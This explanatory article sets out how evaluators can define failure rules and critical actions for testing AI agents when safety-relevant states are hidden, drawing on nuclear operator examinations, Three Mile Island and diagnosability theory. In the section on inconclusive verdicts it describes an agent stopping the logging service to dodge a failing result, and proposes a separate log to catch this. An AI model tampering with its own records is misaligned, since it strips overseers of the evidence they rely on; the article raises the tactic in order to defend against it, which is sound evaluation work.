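# Defining Failure in AI Agent Evaluations When the Safety-Relevant State Cannot Be Observed

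## Hidden states and what an evaluator can know about them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. For example, it may run a command on a server, read the output and use it to choose the next command. When an agent does safety-critical work, such as handling hospital records or controlling a chemical plant, developers and regulators want evidence of how it behaves before anyone relies on it. They usually get that evidence by testing the agent.

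The evaluator, the person or team in charge of the test, sets up a scenario and lets the agent attempt it. One attempt from start to end is a run, and the full record of its observations, actions and results, in order, is the trajectory. A failure rule turns what the evaluator observed into a verdict. The evaluator must choose the rule before the test so that nobody can fit it to the results afterwards.

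Examiners of human operators write such rules too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests reactor operators on simulators, and its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* includes an example of a bad rule to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. Requiring the operator to start the pump before pressure falls to a set lower limit fixes the rule, because both the operator and the examiner can read the pressure.

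Other rules are harder to repair because safety depends on a hidden state, a fact that the agent, the evaluator or both cannot observe directly. Examples include a leak inside a sealed pipe and the agent's reason for an action. Evaluators then use a proxy, something observable that usually varies with the hidden state. A proxy can lead to a miss, where the evaluator passes a run that really failed, or a false alarm, where the evaluator fails a safe run.

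### Who can see the state

In a simulator, the evaluator can know a state that is hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent controls a simulated storage tank with a slow leak, using only a pressure gauge. The simulation computes the true liquid level at every step and writes it to a file the agent cannot open. The evaluator can grade each run against this ground truth, though only for the simulated tank.

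A live system usually has no such file. For example, an agent might restart a company's database after a crash and find that every health check is normal. The crash may still have corrupted some customer records, and neither the agent nor the evaluator can tell at the time. The evaluator has the same evidence as the agent, and sometimes less. An audit months later may show whether any records were corrupted.

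An evaluator can know less than the agent did, because some information reaches the agent but not the evaluator. For example, an agent might look up how far a valve can safely open on the manufacturer's web page, and then open the valve. If the log records the page's address but not its text, and the manufacturer later rewrites the page, the evaluator can't check whether the setting exceeded the limit, even though the limit was in the agent's input. Information hidden in this way is mostly an accident of record-keeping, and a fuller log would make it available to the evaluator.

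A fuller log helps the evaluator much less when the hidden state is inside the agent. For example, when an agent writes a program with a security hole, the evaluator may want to know whether the hole was deliberate or a mistake. The code could look the same either way, and anything the agent writes about its reasons is more evidence to interpret.

A single run can involve more than one of these cases, and a state can move from one case to another over time. For example, investigators may open the machine after an accident and find out what nobody knew at the time.

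### Three Mile Island

The standard example comes from nuclear power. The Three Mile Island plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, had two pressurised water reactors. In these reactors, pumps push water through the core, where uranium fuel heats it, and high pressure stops the water from boiling. A separate tank, the pressuriser, holds water with steam above it and keeps the pressure up. The fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, so the core has to stay under water.

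Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

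They also had no direct measurement of the water level in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so there was no need for a gauge. The staff used the pressurizer's water level as a proxy for the hidden state, which was whether water covered the core. They assumed that the core was covered if the pressurizer held enough water.

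Two minutes into the accident, with pressure falling, emergency pumps came on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely with water, because the pressure then becomes hard to control, and the pressurizer seemed to be filling. Within minutes they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Between five and six minutes in, water in the reactor began to turn to steam. The steam pushed water from the vessel into the pressurizer, so the water level reading they used as a proxy rose while the core was losing coolant. About an hour later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators turned those off too, and the core overheated. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have escaped damage despite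 the stuck valve.

Whether the operators could have known the reactor's water level depends on which instrument readings count as available to them. Pressurizer level alone could not distinguish a full reactor from a boiling one. But a high level together with low pressure pointed to a leak, though the plant's superintendent of technical support had never seen that combination before. The drain pipe below the relief valve also reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor discounted the heat because slight leakage had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time, and he expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and shut. The evidence was in the control room, but it was scattered among more than a hundred alarms.

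Investigators had a better record of events than the crew had, partly by luck, because the reactor's supplier had installed a data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. Even so, it took years to establish the extent of the damage, because nobody could be sure of it without examining the core. According to the NRC's chronology, workers removed the head of the reactor vessel in July 1984.

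An evaluator may learn little from the outcome of one run, as an earlier incident shows. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same supplier. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. But the reactor was at only 9% power, a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. The crew would have passed under a failure rule based on core damage but failed under one based on their action, which was similar to one that helped wreck the reactor at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

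### From diagnosing events to protecting functions

The emergency procedures of the time were event-oriented, meaning that an operator first worked out which accident was under way and then followed the instructions for it. This required the operator to see the hidden state, or at least infer it correctly under pressure. After the accident, the NRC set out under *Task HF4* to upgrade the procedures so that operators could control an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event".

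Corcoran, Porter and colleagues gave the reasoning behind such a change in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation* (1981). They argued that the next serious threat would differ from the Three Mile Island sequence, so it was unwise to concentrate improvements on that sequence. They proposed that operators instead monitor ten safety functions, which they defined as groups of actions that prevent core melt or minimise the release of radiation. These functions protect the core, keep the containment building intact, prevent indirect releases and maintain the auxiliary systems that the other functions need. Plants have two or more ways of accomplishing these functions, and which of them will work depends on what equipment is operable and whether conditions such as pressure are within the equipment's design range. An operator who cannot identify the event can still check each function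 and find a way to restore it.

Operators then act on a symptom. A useful one is the gap between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point at the current pressure, both of which ordinary instruments supply. When the gap closes, the coolant has reached saturation, the point at which it turns to steam. A rule to keep emergency water flowing until the gap reopens would apply equally to a stuck valve, a cracked pipe and a leak nobody had anticipated. At Three Mile Island, the rule would have required operators to restore full flow by the sixth minute.

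Diagnosis remained part of emergency procedures. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two tracks at the Point Lepreau station in Canada, one for upsets whose cause the operators recognise and for which a specific procedure exists, and another for upsets in which the critical safety parameters have left their defined range.

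Symptoms can also be ambiguous. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report by Wood-Leaver and Associates, accepts that the new approach could work in theory. But it warns that even if operators attend to a few functions, different accidents with similar symptoms may still lead to an unclear diagnosis and an ineffective response. The report proposes tracing possible accident sequences on branching diagrams of operator actions and checking that the guidance works along each branch.

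Saturation was ambiguous because two conditions can produce it, as a speaker points out in a transcript from NRC's library. The plant may have cooled too fast without losing any coolant, and can then recover with no real danger of uncovering the core. Or it may have a leak and be on its way to inadequate core cooling. The regulator wanted a way to tell these apart. *Post-implementation review of inadequate core cooling instrumentation* lists the main requirements: an unambiguous indication that inadequate cooling was approaching or present, and consideration of a direct measurement of water level.

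An ambiguous symptom is a problem for an operator only when the conditions that could produce it call for different responses. An evaluator who must say whether a run was safe has a harder task, because the verdict must differ between safe and unsafe conditions even when both call for the same response.

### The problem stated formally

The complete history of a run, *h*, contains every state of the system, including hidden ones, and all of the agent's actions. Failure is a property of this history, with *F*(*h*) = 1 if the run was a failure and 0 if it was not. The evaluator sees only *O*(*h*), the record of what instruments and logs captured. The verdict can depend only on this record, so it has the form *V* = *r*(*O*(*h*)), where *r* is the failure rule.

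If two histories leave the same record, so that *O*(*h*₁) = *O*(*h*₂), but the first is a failure and the second is safe, the rule gets the same input for both. It therefore returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one. A more experienced grader or a more capable AI model would not help, because each would be applying some rule *r* to the same record. A rule that is right about every run exists only if no failed history leaves the same record as a safe one.

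When safe and unsafe runs leave the same record, the evaluator can still choose which errors to make. Suppose 100 runs leave the same record, and 30 of them were unsafe.

| Rule for this record | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every run | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fail every run | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Fail each run with probability 0.3 | 21 on average | 21 on average | 42 on average |

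If 30% of the runs with a given record were unsafe, passing them all produces fewer errors than failing a random 30% of them. But failing them all is the better policy if the loss from a miss is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the loss from a false alarm. In general, let *p* be the probability that a run with this record was unsafe, *L*ₘ the loss from a miss and *L*ₐ the loss from a false alarm. Failing the runs gives a lower expected loss when *p* exceeds *L*ₐ/(*L*ₐ + *L*ₘ).

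The 30% is a share of the runs that left this particular record. The share of all unsafe runs that the rule misses also depends on the other records. An evaluator who never learns the ground truth cannot calculate the 30%, and a figure from one set of scenarios may not carry over to another in which leaks are rarer.

The changes that followed Three Mile Island illustrate both direct ways around the limit. A gauge in the vessel changes *O*, so histories that used to leave the same record now leave different ones. Symptom-based procedures make it possible to change *F*. Instead of asking whether the core was covered, the examiner asks whether the crew responded to the visible symptoms as the procedure required, perhaps by a particular step in the procedure. The record is enough to answer this question for every run, but it is a different question from the original. A crew may follow the procedure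 and still lose the core, and at Davis-Besse a crew made a dangerous mistake without losing it.

### Diagnosability and the inconclusive verdict

Control engineers have studied when a record is good enough to reveal a hidden fault. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) is the classic treatment. A discrete-event system moves from state to state through separate events, such as a valve opening or a pump starting. Sensors register only some of these events, and faults are among the unregistered ones. The system is diagnosable if there is a fixed number *n* such that, whenever at least *n* events have followed a fault, no fault-free history could have produced the same observations.

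In the relief valve example, if the only observable events are the valve opening and the light going out, a stuck valve can never be distinguished from a closed one, so the system is not diagnosable. Suppose a thermometer is added to the drain pipe, and the pipe always cools within half an hour of the valve closing. If the pipe is still hot half an hour after the light goes out, the valve must be stuck, so the fault is now diagnosable after a delay. But if a second, harmless leak can keep the pipe just as hot, the two cases are again indistinguishable, which is roughly why the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island discounted his temperature reading.

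Sampath and colleagues also gave a test for the property. It uses a second machine, the diagnoser, which reads the observable events and keeps a list of every state the system could be in, each labelled by whether a fault has occurred on the way there. The system fails the test if the diagnoser can loop forever with both labels on its list, provided the system can actually produce the events in that loop both with and without the fault.

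An evaluator can apply this reasoning when designing a test, before paying for runs. The delay between the fault and the decisive reading is especially important. Unlike an operator with a draining reactor, someone who grades the record afterwards can wait half an hour for that reading, but only if the run lasts that long. If the test stops ten minutes after the fault, the record will be ambiguous even though the system is diagnosable in principle.

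The theory requires a complete model of the system's states and events, which an evaluator may have for a small simulator but is unlikely to have for a live computer network or for the agent itself. It also ignores likelihood, so a fault is undiagnosable if even one safe history produces the same record, however improbable that history is.

An evaluation rule can allow an inconclusive verdict when the record does not settle whether the agent failed. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a program against a rule while the program runs, makes this idea precise. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts on an unfinished execution: "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if every possible continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose an agent must never delete a backup.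 One deletion makes the verdict permanently false, because no later action can undo the violation. If the agent must instead eventually answer every alarm, the verdict stays inconclusive however long the execution runs, because the agent might still answer the outstanding alarms or might ignore the next one. A violation of this rule can be detected only if the rule includes a deadline.

Their monitor observes all the relevant events so far but is uncertain about future ones. An evaluator with a finished run has no future events to predict, but some of the past ones are hidden. The definition carries over if one replaces the possible continuations with the possible histories that fit the record. A run then fails if every such history is a failure, passes if none is, and is otherwise inconclusive. All 100 runs in the worked example would be inconclusive, so the evaluator would make no misses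 or false alarms but would learn nothing about which 30 were unsafe.

Taken literally, that definition would cover almost every run outside a small simulator, because an evaluator can nearly always think of some failed history that fits the record. In practice, the evaluator has to set a tolerance. For example, the evaluator might pass a run if the probability of failure given its record is below 1%, fail it if the probability is above 95%, and call the rest inconclusive. This allows some missed failures, up to one in every hundred passes if the probabilities are right. An agent may also avoid a failing result by stopping the logging service partway through a run, because more safe histories then fit what remains of the record and the result may be inconclusive instead. The evaluator can prevent this by counting any interruption of the record by the agent as a failure in its own right, provided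 that a separate log that the agent can't reach records the interruption.

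## Choosing the actions that count as safety-critical

An evaluator who cannot see the safety-relevant state can judge the agent by its actions instead, but must decide which actions count. A run may contain hundreds of actions, and the agent could get most of them wrong without endangering anything. A safety-critical action, which nuclear examiners call a critical task, is one that would endanger safety in the given scenario if the agent omitted it or did it wrong.

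Simulator tests for nuclear plant operators treat very few actions as critical. The NRC's *Form 3.3-1 Scenario Outline* (2023) describes a scenario for the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin with eight events, including a vibrating fan, fish clogging the cooling-water intake and a coolant leak that suddenly grows. The list of actions expected from the crew runs to 19 pages, but only two actions are critical tasks. The crew must shut off a relief valve that has stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island, and must shut down the reactor by hand when the automatic shutdown fails. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021), an applicant who fails more than one critical task fails the simulator test.

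### The selection criteria

Section ES-3.3 of NUREG-1021, Revision 12, the 2021 edition of the NRC's examination standards, allows examiners to designate a task as critical if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- It directly restores a safety function.
- The emergency procedures order it, and it is essential to the overall strategy for dealing with the event.
- It prevents a challenge to plant safety.

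When a plant has a list of safety functions, the easiest criterion to apply is whether an action restores one of them. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), which answers questions about the examinations, lists six for Westinghouse reactors: control of the nuclear reaction, core cooling, a heat sink, an intact coolant system, containment and enough coolant. Some other designs have no defined safety functions, so the NRC included the other criteria.

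Evaluators of software agents may also lack such a list and have to write one. For an agent that runs a hospital's records system, the functions might be to keep the records correct, available to staff and closed to outsiders. Restarting a crashed database would count as safety-critical because it makes the records available again, but writing a summary of the incident would not.

An emergency procedure includes many actions, but an action is essential only if omitting it or performing it incorrectly would degrade the strategy that the scenario requires. An evaluator with a simulation can test an action by omitting it and carrying out all the others. If the rest of the strategy still works, the omitted action was not essential.

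The criterion about preventing a challenge covers actions taken before any function is lost. When the relief valve sticks open at Point Beach, the core is still covered and cool, but the coolant would reach saturation if the crew did nothing. This criterion could easily cover too much, because almost any precaution prevents some danger. The NRC's examples are narrower, and most are conditions that would force the crew to change strategy, for example by moving to a procedure for recovering a function already in serious trouble. An evaluator of software agents could similarly ask whether omitting an action would force a change of plan, such as restoring the whole system from a backup instead of repairing one table.

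An action must meet the criteria for being critical, however easy its limit is to measure. The NRC makes this point about examiners who set the limit at the pressure or water level that triggers an automatic shutdown. The limit helps them judge whether the crew performed the task, but it does not make the task critical. Log timestamps make it easy to test whether an agent answers an alert within five minutes, but a late answer is not a safety failure if nothing depends on it.

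### Four elements of a critical task

A task that meets a criterion also needs four elements before examiners can use it: a cue, performance feedback, a success path and a measurable performance standard. Each of the invented agent tests below lacks one of these elements.

The cue is the signal that an action is due. It may be an instrument reading, an alarm, a message or a step in a procedure, and it need not show that the action is critical. Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is filling up, and the only warning goes to an email inbox that the agent cannot open. The agent does nothing and the server crashes. The evaluator has found a fault in the alerting but learned nothing about how the agent responds to warnings. An agent that happened to clear the disk every hour would pass the same test without noticing that the disk was filling up.

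A cue can also give too much help. Reactor operators work from written procedures, so a procedure step is a fair cue for them. But if the deployed agent will have no instruction to clear the disk at 90%, putting one in the test makes the task easier than it will be in deployment.

Performance feedback shows a crew that their action is having an effect, or that their inaction is making things worse. Suppose an agent orders a valve to close and receives the reply "command accepted" whether or not the valve moves, the same fault that the indicator light at Three Mile Island had. If the valve jams, even a capable agent has no reason to try the backup valve, so the evaluator cannot tell a capable agent from one that would have ignored the problem.

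The NRC applies the feedback requirement strictly. Operators have to classify emergencies by severity, but examiners may not use this as a critical task in a simulator scenario because nothing shows the applicant whether the classification was right. This rule applies even though the task has a cue, a success path and a measurable standard. However, the feedback does not have to warn the crew that they are nearing the limit.

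A task has a success path if whoever is being tested can complete it during the scenario. Suppose an agent must halt a faulty payment job, but its account lacks permission to do so. Every agent fails, and the evaluator reports a 100% failure rate caused entirely by the permission settings. Every agent also fails if the job takes ten minutes to halt and the run ends after five. The evaluator can catch both problems by having a person or a script try to complete the scenario before the first run.

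Tindell's *Critical Tasks*, a set of NRC slides on writing simulator scenarios, adds that the crew must be able to fail. If the payment job halts by itself after a minute, an agent that does nothing will pass.

A measurable performance standard names an action that examiners can observe and a limit by which the crew must complete it. Suppose the standard is only that the agent "responds appropriately" to a suspicious login. If one agent locks the account and another emails its owner, one grader might pass both agents and a second grader only the first, and they could not use the standard to settle the disagreement. They could if it required the agent to lock the account. For the same reason, examiners cannot use "understands the significance of the alarm" as a standard.

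### Why criticality depends on the scenario

An action can be critical in one scenario and unimportant in another. If one of a reactor's high-pressure emergency pumps fails to start after a large pipe break, the crew's strategy stays the same, but the crew must act differently if the break is small and no other high-pressure pump is available.

Groups of plant owners keep general lists of critical tasks, and the NRC encourages examination writers to consult them. But each list is based on assumed accident sequences, and a given scenario may involve different equipment failures, so writers have to check every task against the criteria again. An evaluator who copies critical actions from one agent benchmark into another should also recheck each action against the criteria.

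Taking manual control of an automatic safety system is a critical task only if the automatic start failed. In the Point Beach scenario, the leak should trigger an automatic reactor shutdown, but the control rods stay out of the core, the lights that show inserted rods remain dark, and reactor power stays above 5%. The crew must then insert the rods using two manual switches, only one of which works. If the automatic shutdown had worked, the rods would already have been inserted, so using the switches could not have been a critical task.

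A task also stops being critical when no action could succeed. If the manual system has failed too and nothing the crew does would work, examiners should not designate the task as critical, although they may still identify a critical task afterwards if the crew seriously departed from the procedures. In a software test, suppose an intruder has copied every file on a server before the agent receives its first warning. Cutting the intruder's connection can no longer keep those files secret, so it is a critical action only if it protects something else, such as files on another server.

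The agent's own mistakes can change which actions are critical during a run. Tindell describes an applicant who accidentally causes a station blackout, a loss of the plant's alternating-current power. The plant then automatically starts the cooldown that the applicant was supposed to perform as a critical task. Tindell does not say in the slides what the examiner should do. Under the rule on automatic systems, the cooldown should no longer count, because the applicant has neither performed it nor failed to. Similarly, an agent that crashes the payment server also stops the faulty payment job, and the evaluator should decide before the test whether that counts as success.

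### Selection by expert panel

Medical researchers have used expert panels to choose critical actions. In a 2017 study, researchers at eight simulation centres filmed 263 board-certified anaesthesiologists managing emergencies on a mannequin. One of the four scenarios involved hidden internal bleeding. Ten experts advised on the scenarios and the scoring. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members give opinions in rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts agreed on 72 critical performance elements, between 16 and 20 for each scenario, and a rater could mark each one as present or absent.

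Across 284 simulated emergencies, participants performed a median of 81% of the elements. They missed at least four elements in 46% of the emergencies. The participants were volunteers and younger on average than American anaesthesiologists as a whole, so these figures may not hold for the profession.

The panel's lists are much longer than the NRC's, partly because they include good practice as well as necessary actions. In a scenario with a dangerous heart rhythm, 47% of participants announced that the rhythm was or could be atrial fibrillation, but 82% gave the electric shock that treats it. Announcing the diagnosis helps the team, but it would not meet the NRC's criteria unless the treatment depended on it. An evaluator could ask a panel to propose actions and then remove those that meet none of the NRC's criteria.

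All the elements also counted equally, so a high score could hide a dangerous omission. Malignant hyperthermia is a life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetics and is treated with the drug dantrolene. In the malignant hyperthermia scenario, participants performed a median of 84% of the elements, but 14 of the 60 never gave dantrolene. With a pass mark of 80%, some of those 14 might have passed.

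The scores may overstate what participants would have done unaided. Actors playing the other staff gave scripted hints when a scenario would otherwise have stalled. If nobody had given the electric shock by 12 minutes, the actor playing the surgeon suggested it. An element counted no matter when it happened, so the 82% may include people who needed the hint.

Raters graded separate actions more consistently than overall competence. Their scores for the share of elements performed had an average reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. But when they judged whether someone had performed at the level of a board-certified anaesthesiologist, they disagreed in 11 of the 39 emergencies that more than one rater had scored for this comparison. These are different measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

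A follow-up, *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, warned that performance in one clinical situation may not predict performance in another. A reliable estimate therefore needs many samples. If the same is true of agents, an evaluator will learn more from adding scenarios than from adding critical actions to one scenario.

### A ruptured steam generator tube

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils separate water outside them. The reactor water is at much higher pressure, so if a tube breaks, radioactive water pours into the steam side. The NRC's *Issue 163 Multiple Steam Generator Tube Leakage* explains that this water could escape through a safety valve that sticks open, and that the loss could leave too little water to cool the core in the long term.

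The control room crew cannot see the break, so they infer it from radiation on the steam side, a rising water level in one generator, and falling level and pressure in the pressurizer. They must then isolate that generator by stopping feedwater from entering it and steam from leaving it. Examiners made this isolation a critical task in an older NRC examination at Point Beach.

The rest of the strategy depends on isolating the ruptured generator, although isolation does not stop the leak. The crew cool the reactor by releasing steam from the intact generators, then lower the reactor's pressure until it matches that of the ruptured generator and water stops flowing through the break. This requires the ruptured generator to stay at a higher pressure than the others. According to *Scenario 4*, an examination scenario for the Salem plant in New Jersey, if the crew fail to isolate the ruptured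 generator, the pressure difference disappears and they have to use a contingency procedure that delays the recovery.

A tube rupture at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on 14 March 1993 shows why the evaluator must define the cue carefully. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993), a radiation monitor on the steam line gave an alarm early on, and the operators suspected a rupture. The alarm cleared shortly after they shut down the reactor, apparently because the monitor had been detecting a short-lived form of nitrogen, which the reactor produced less of after shutdown. An automatic safety signal had cut off a second group of monitors, and a third monitor was reading only a quarter to a sixth of the true radioactivity.

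The diagnostic procedure had operators consider only alarms that were active when they reached the relevant step. None was active, so they missed the diagnosis twice. They isolated the generator nearly three hours after the break. In their simulator training, at least one radiation monitor had always been in alarm during a tube rupture.

The cue in the worked example therefore includes an alarm that has already cleared. An evaluator should also vary the cue between scenarios, because an agent developed and tested with the same alarm may come to depend on it.

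### A data migration with hidden corruption

Suppose an agent is moving an insurance company's records from an old database to a new one in 100 large batches. A bug in the conversion program changes the amounts on some policies, but the program still reports success. The company will delete the old database after the migration. Comparing every record would take days, so after each batch a tool compares 200 randomly chosen records with the originals. Staff keep updating records during the move, so one or two harmless mismatches in a batch are normal, but three or more make corruption likely.

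The agent should then stop the migration. This action is safety-critical because it prevents the company from deleting its only correct copies. If the program stopped itself at three mismatches, the agent's action would be safety-critical only in scenarios where the automatic stop had failed.

The evaluator also has to make the corruption common enough for the cue to appear. If the bug changes 3% of records, 94% of batches will produce at least three mismatches, even without counting harmless ones. If it changes 0.1%, and each sample also contains one harmless mismatch, fewer than 2% of batches will produce three or more. About 17% of runs would then finish all 100 batches without a cue, and the evaluator could not fairly blame the agent for continuing in those runs.

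The entries for both examples are below.

| | Tube rupture | Data migration |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The water level rises in one generator, and a radiation monitor on its steam side has given an alarm since the event began, even if the alarm has cleared | At least three of the 200 sampled records in a batch differ from the originals |
| Action | Stop feedwater from entering the generator and steam from leaving it | Stop the migration and keep the old database |
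| Feedback | Both flows fall to zero, and the generator's pressure holds while the crew cool the reactor with the others; without isolation, its pressure falls too | The number of moved records stops rising; without a stop, it keeps rising and more mismatches appear |
| Success path | The isolation valves work, and an intact generator can cool the reactor | The agent has permission to stop the job, the stop command works and the old database still exists |
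| Limit | Open | Open |

In the tube rupture, the water level would be poor feedback because reactor water keeps entering the isolated generator until the pressures match. The level can therefore keep rising after the crew have done everything correctly. Similarly, the agent in the migration may see the record count stop without ever learning whether the mismatches came from the bug or from staff updates.

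## Setting the point at which an action has failed

The tube rupture and the data migration both still lack a boundary condition, the limit by which the crew or agent must act. Many instructions take the form "do X when Y happens", which gives a cue and an action but no deadline. The NRC's rule about starting a pump below 1,400 pounds per square inch has this fault, since an operator can wait until the pressure reaches 0 without breaking the rule. The NRC therefore advises examination writers to ask how an operator could fail the task as well as how they would complete it.

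A lower limit fixes the pump rule, but its value determines which operators fail. Coolant at 550°F boils if the pressure drops to about 1,045 pounds per square inch, so an operator who waits until the pressure reaches 900 has let it boil. Boiling is therefore a physical reason to set the limit near 1,045, but a limit of 1,300 would need some other reason.

### Preferred and alternative limits

The NRC's examination standards divide limits into preferred and alternative ones. The right-hand column below gives invented equivalents for an agent that runs a hospital's records system.

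| | NRC's limit | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | A safety function is severely challenged or lost | Staff can no longer open patient records |
| Preferred | The crew must change their emergency strategy | Technicians must restore the whole system from a backup instead of repairing one table |
| Preferred | The time allowed for a time-critical action runs out | The backup battery, which lasted 30 minutes in tests, runs down before the agent shuts the servers down safely |
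| Preferred | The plant reaches a safety limit in its technical specifications, the operating conditions attached to its licence | The server room reaches the highest temperature at which the manufacturer allows the disks to run |
| Alternative | A measured quantity passes an agreed value | The disk is 95% full |
| Alternative | A reasonable, agreed time runs out | Ten minutes have passed since the first alert |
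| Alternative | The crew leave the procedure that first orders the action | The agent closes the checklist for a failing disk without having moved the data |

Most of the preferred limits mark a point where the plant's condition or the crew's options get worse. A time limit marks that point indirectly, because engineers have calculated how long the crew has before reaching it. The NRC accepts a time limit only if the assumptions behind it still hold in the scenario. For example, if the hospital's battery is half charged when the power fails, the 30-minute limit no longer applies.

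The chief examiner and the company that runs the plant must agree on the value or time in an alternative limit. The NRC's rules for another part of the examination, where an applicant carries out a single task on request, give an idea of what a reasonable time might be. The examiner stops the task if the applicant has taken more than twice the validated time because they used the wrong procedure or equipment, provided the plant's responses gave enough information to correct the error.

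In its answers to examination writers, last updated in 2025, the NRC says they must consider the preferred limits first and may use an alternative only if no preferred limit is possible. For example, a slow leak might take three hours to threaten the core, but a scenario usually runs for only 60 to 90 minutes. The pressure or water level that triggers an automatic shutdown also counts as an alternative limit. One reason for the order of preference is that a plant usually deteriorates more, and more visibly, on the way to a preferred limit, so a crew that has not acted gets clearer signs that waiting is making things worse.

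The NRC forbids arbitrary limits, using the dictionary sense of "arbitrary" as seeming to happen at random or by chance. An alternative limit is not arbitrary in itself, but the examiner and the company must check it and write it on the test forms while preparing the examination. Tindell also tells writers to record an objective justification, especially for an alternative limit.

The justification matters because a developer and an evaluator can easily agree on an arbitrary limit, such as ten minutes, just because it is a round number. If they write down that the disk fills about twelve minutes after the alert and that clearing space takes two minutes, an outsider can check the ten-minute limit and will know when to change it.

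The NRC cannot fix every limit in advance. When an applicant's own mistake creates a new critical task, the lead examiner decides during the test when to end the scenario, and the applicant has until then to recover. An agent evaluator could instead set a general rule before the test, such as letting every run continue for 15 minutes after an unplanned failure.

### Limits that the examinee cannot see

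An evaluator with a simulator can set the limit on the hidden state, because the feedback in a critical task need not show how close the limit is. In the earlier example of a leaking storage tank, the evaluator could require the agent to close the supply valve before the level falls to the tank's outlet, where the pump would start to draw air. The agent never sees the level, but it sees the pressure falling, which is a reason to act. If the pressure gauge were stuck at its normal reading, the same limit would be unfair, because the agent would have neither a cue nor feedback.

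Evaluators must decide separately whether to tell the examinee about a limit. NRC examiners who ask applicants to perform a single task tell them beforehand if it is time-critical. An evaluator testing whether an agent recognises urgency for itself should not include this information in the instructions, unless the deployed agent would also be told.

### Four limits from NRC training slides

Tindell's 2026 training slides include time limits from two plants for the same task, isolating a steam generator with a ruptured tube. The crew have 15 minutes at one plant and 70 at the other.

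The 15-minute limit starts when a dump valve, which releases steam from the generator, opens inadvertently. As its justification, Tindell cites the criteria for a site area emergency, the second most serious of the NRC's four emergency classes. The 70-minute limit starts when the crew enter the tube rupture procedure. It comes from an assumption in the final safety analysis report, in which a plant's owner analyses how the plant would withstand accidents.

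Suppose a crew enter the procedure at 10:00, a dump valve opens at 10:20 and they isolate the generator at 10:50. The 70-minute limit starts when they enter the procedure and the 15-minute limit starts when the valve opens, so they have met the first with 20 minutes to spare and missed the second by 15 minutes. If no dump valve opens, the 15-minute limit never starts, and a crew could leave the generator unisolated for the whole scenario without missing it. An evaluator who borrows a time limit from another test must therefore check that its starting event and justification also fit the new test.

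In another slide, a crew must start a pump by hand before the water level in a boiling-water reactor's vessel falls to -162 inches. The reading is negative because the gauge's zero is well above the fuel. This example includes the part that was missing from the 1,400-pound rule. Tindell does not explain the number on the slide, but at some boiling-water reactors it is roughly the top of the fuel, where core cooling would be severely challenged.

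Even so, the limit applies to starting the pump, and the vessel may not begin to refill immediately. Suppose the level is falling by 4 inches a minute and keeps falling for two minutes after the pump starts. A crew who start the pump at -161 inches meet the limit of -162, but the level then drops to -169. To keep the level from going below -162, the evaluator would have to set the limit at -154. In general, the limit on an action should be reached before the harmful value by a margin equal to the rate of change multiplied by the delay.

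In another example, water is leaking from the torus, a ring-shaped pool at a boiling-water reactor, and the crew cannot isolate the leak. One of the emergency pumps runs on steam and exhausts it into the pool, where it condenses. If the water level is below 10.75 feet, the steam enters the air space above the water instead. But the crew only have to shut off the pump before the level falls below 9.58 feet.

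The limit is therefore more than a foot below the point where the harm begins. If the level falls by a tenth of a foot a minute, a crew could run the pump for nearly 12 minutes after steam began to enter the air space and still pass. Tindell asks his audience what justifies this limit but does not answer. It could be justified if 9.58 feet is the level at which the crew have to change strategy, or if engineers have calculated that the containment can take the extra steam. Without a reason of this kind, the limit should be at least 10.75 feet.

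### Isolation times at the Halden simulator

In *International HRA Empirical Study*, Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) recorded how long real crews took to isolate a ruptured generator. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for predicting how operators will perform and how likely they are to fail. To compare its predictions with what crews did, the researchers needed a definition of failure.

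Fourteen three-operator crews each had eight hours of instruction and practice on a research simulator run by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Every crew then faced a plain tube rupture, a masked one, and two loss-of-feedwater scenarios, in an order chosen to limit the effects of learning.

In the plain scenario, radiation alarms on the steam side appeared almost at once. In the masked scenario, a main steam line broke at nearly the same moment as the tube. The reactor shut down and valves closed off the steam lines. The researchers had disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side. When the crews reached the procedure step for checking radiation, most found no sign of a tube rupture. Most crews eventually inferred the rupture from the rising water level in one generator.

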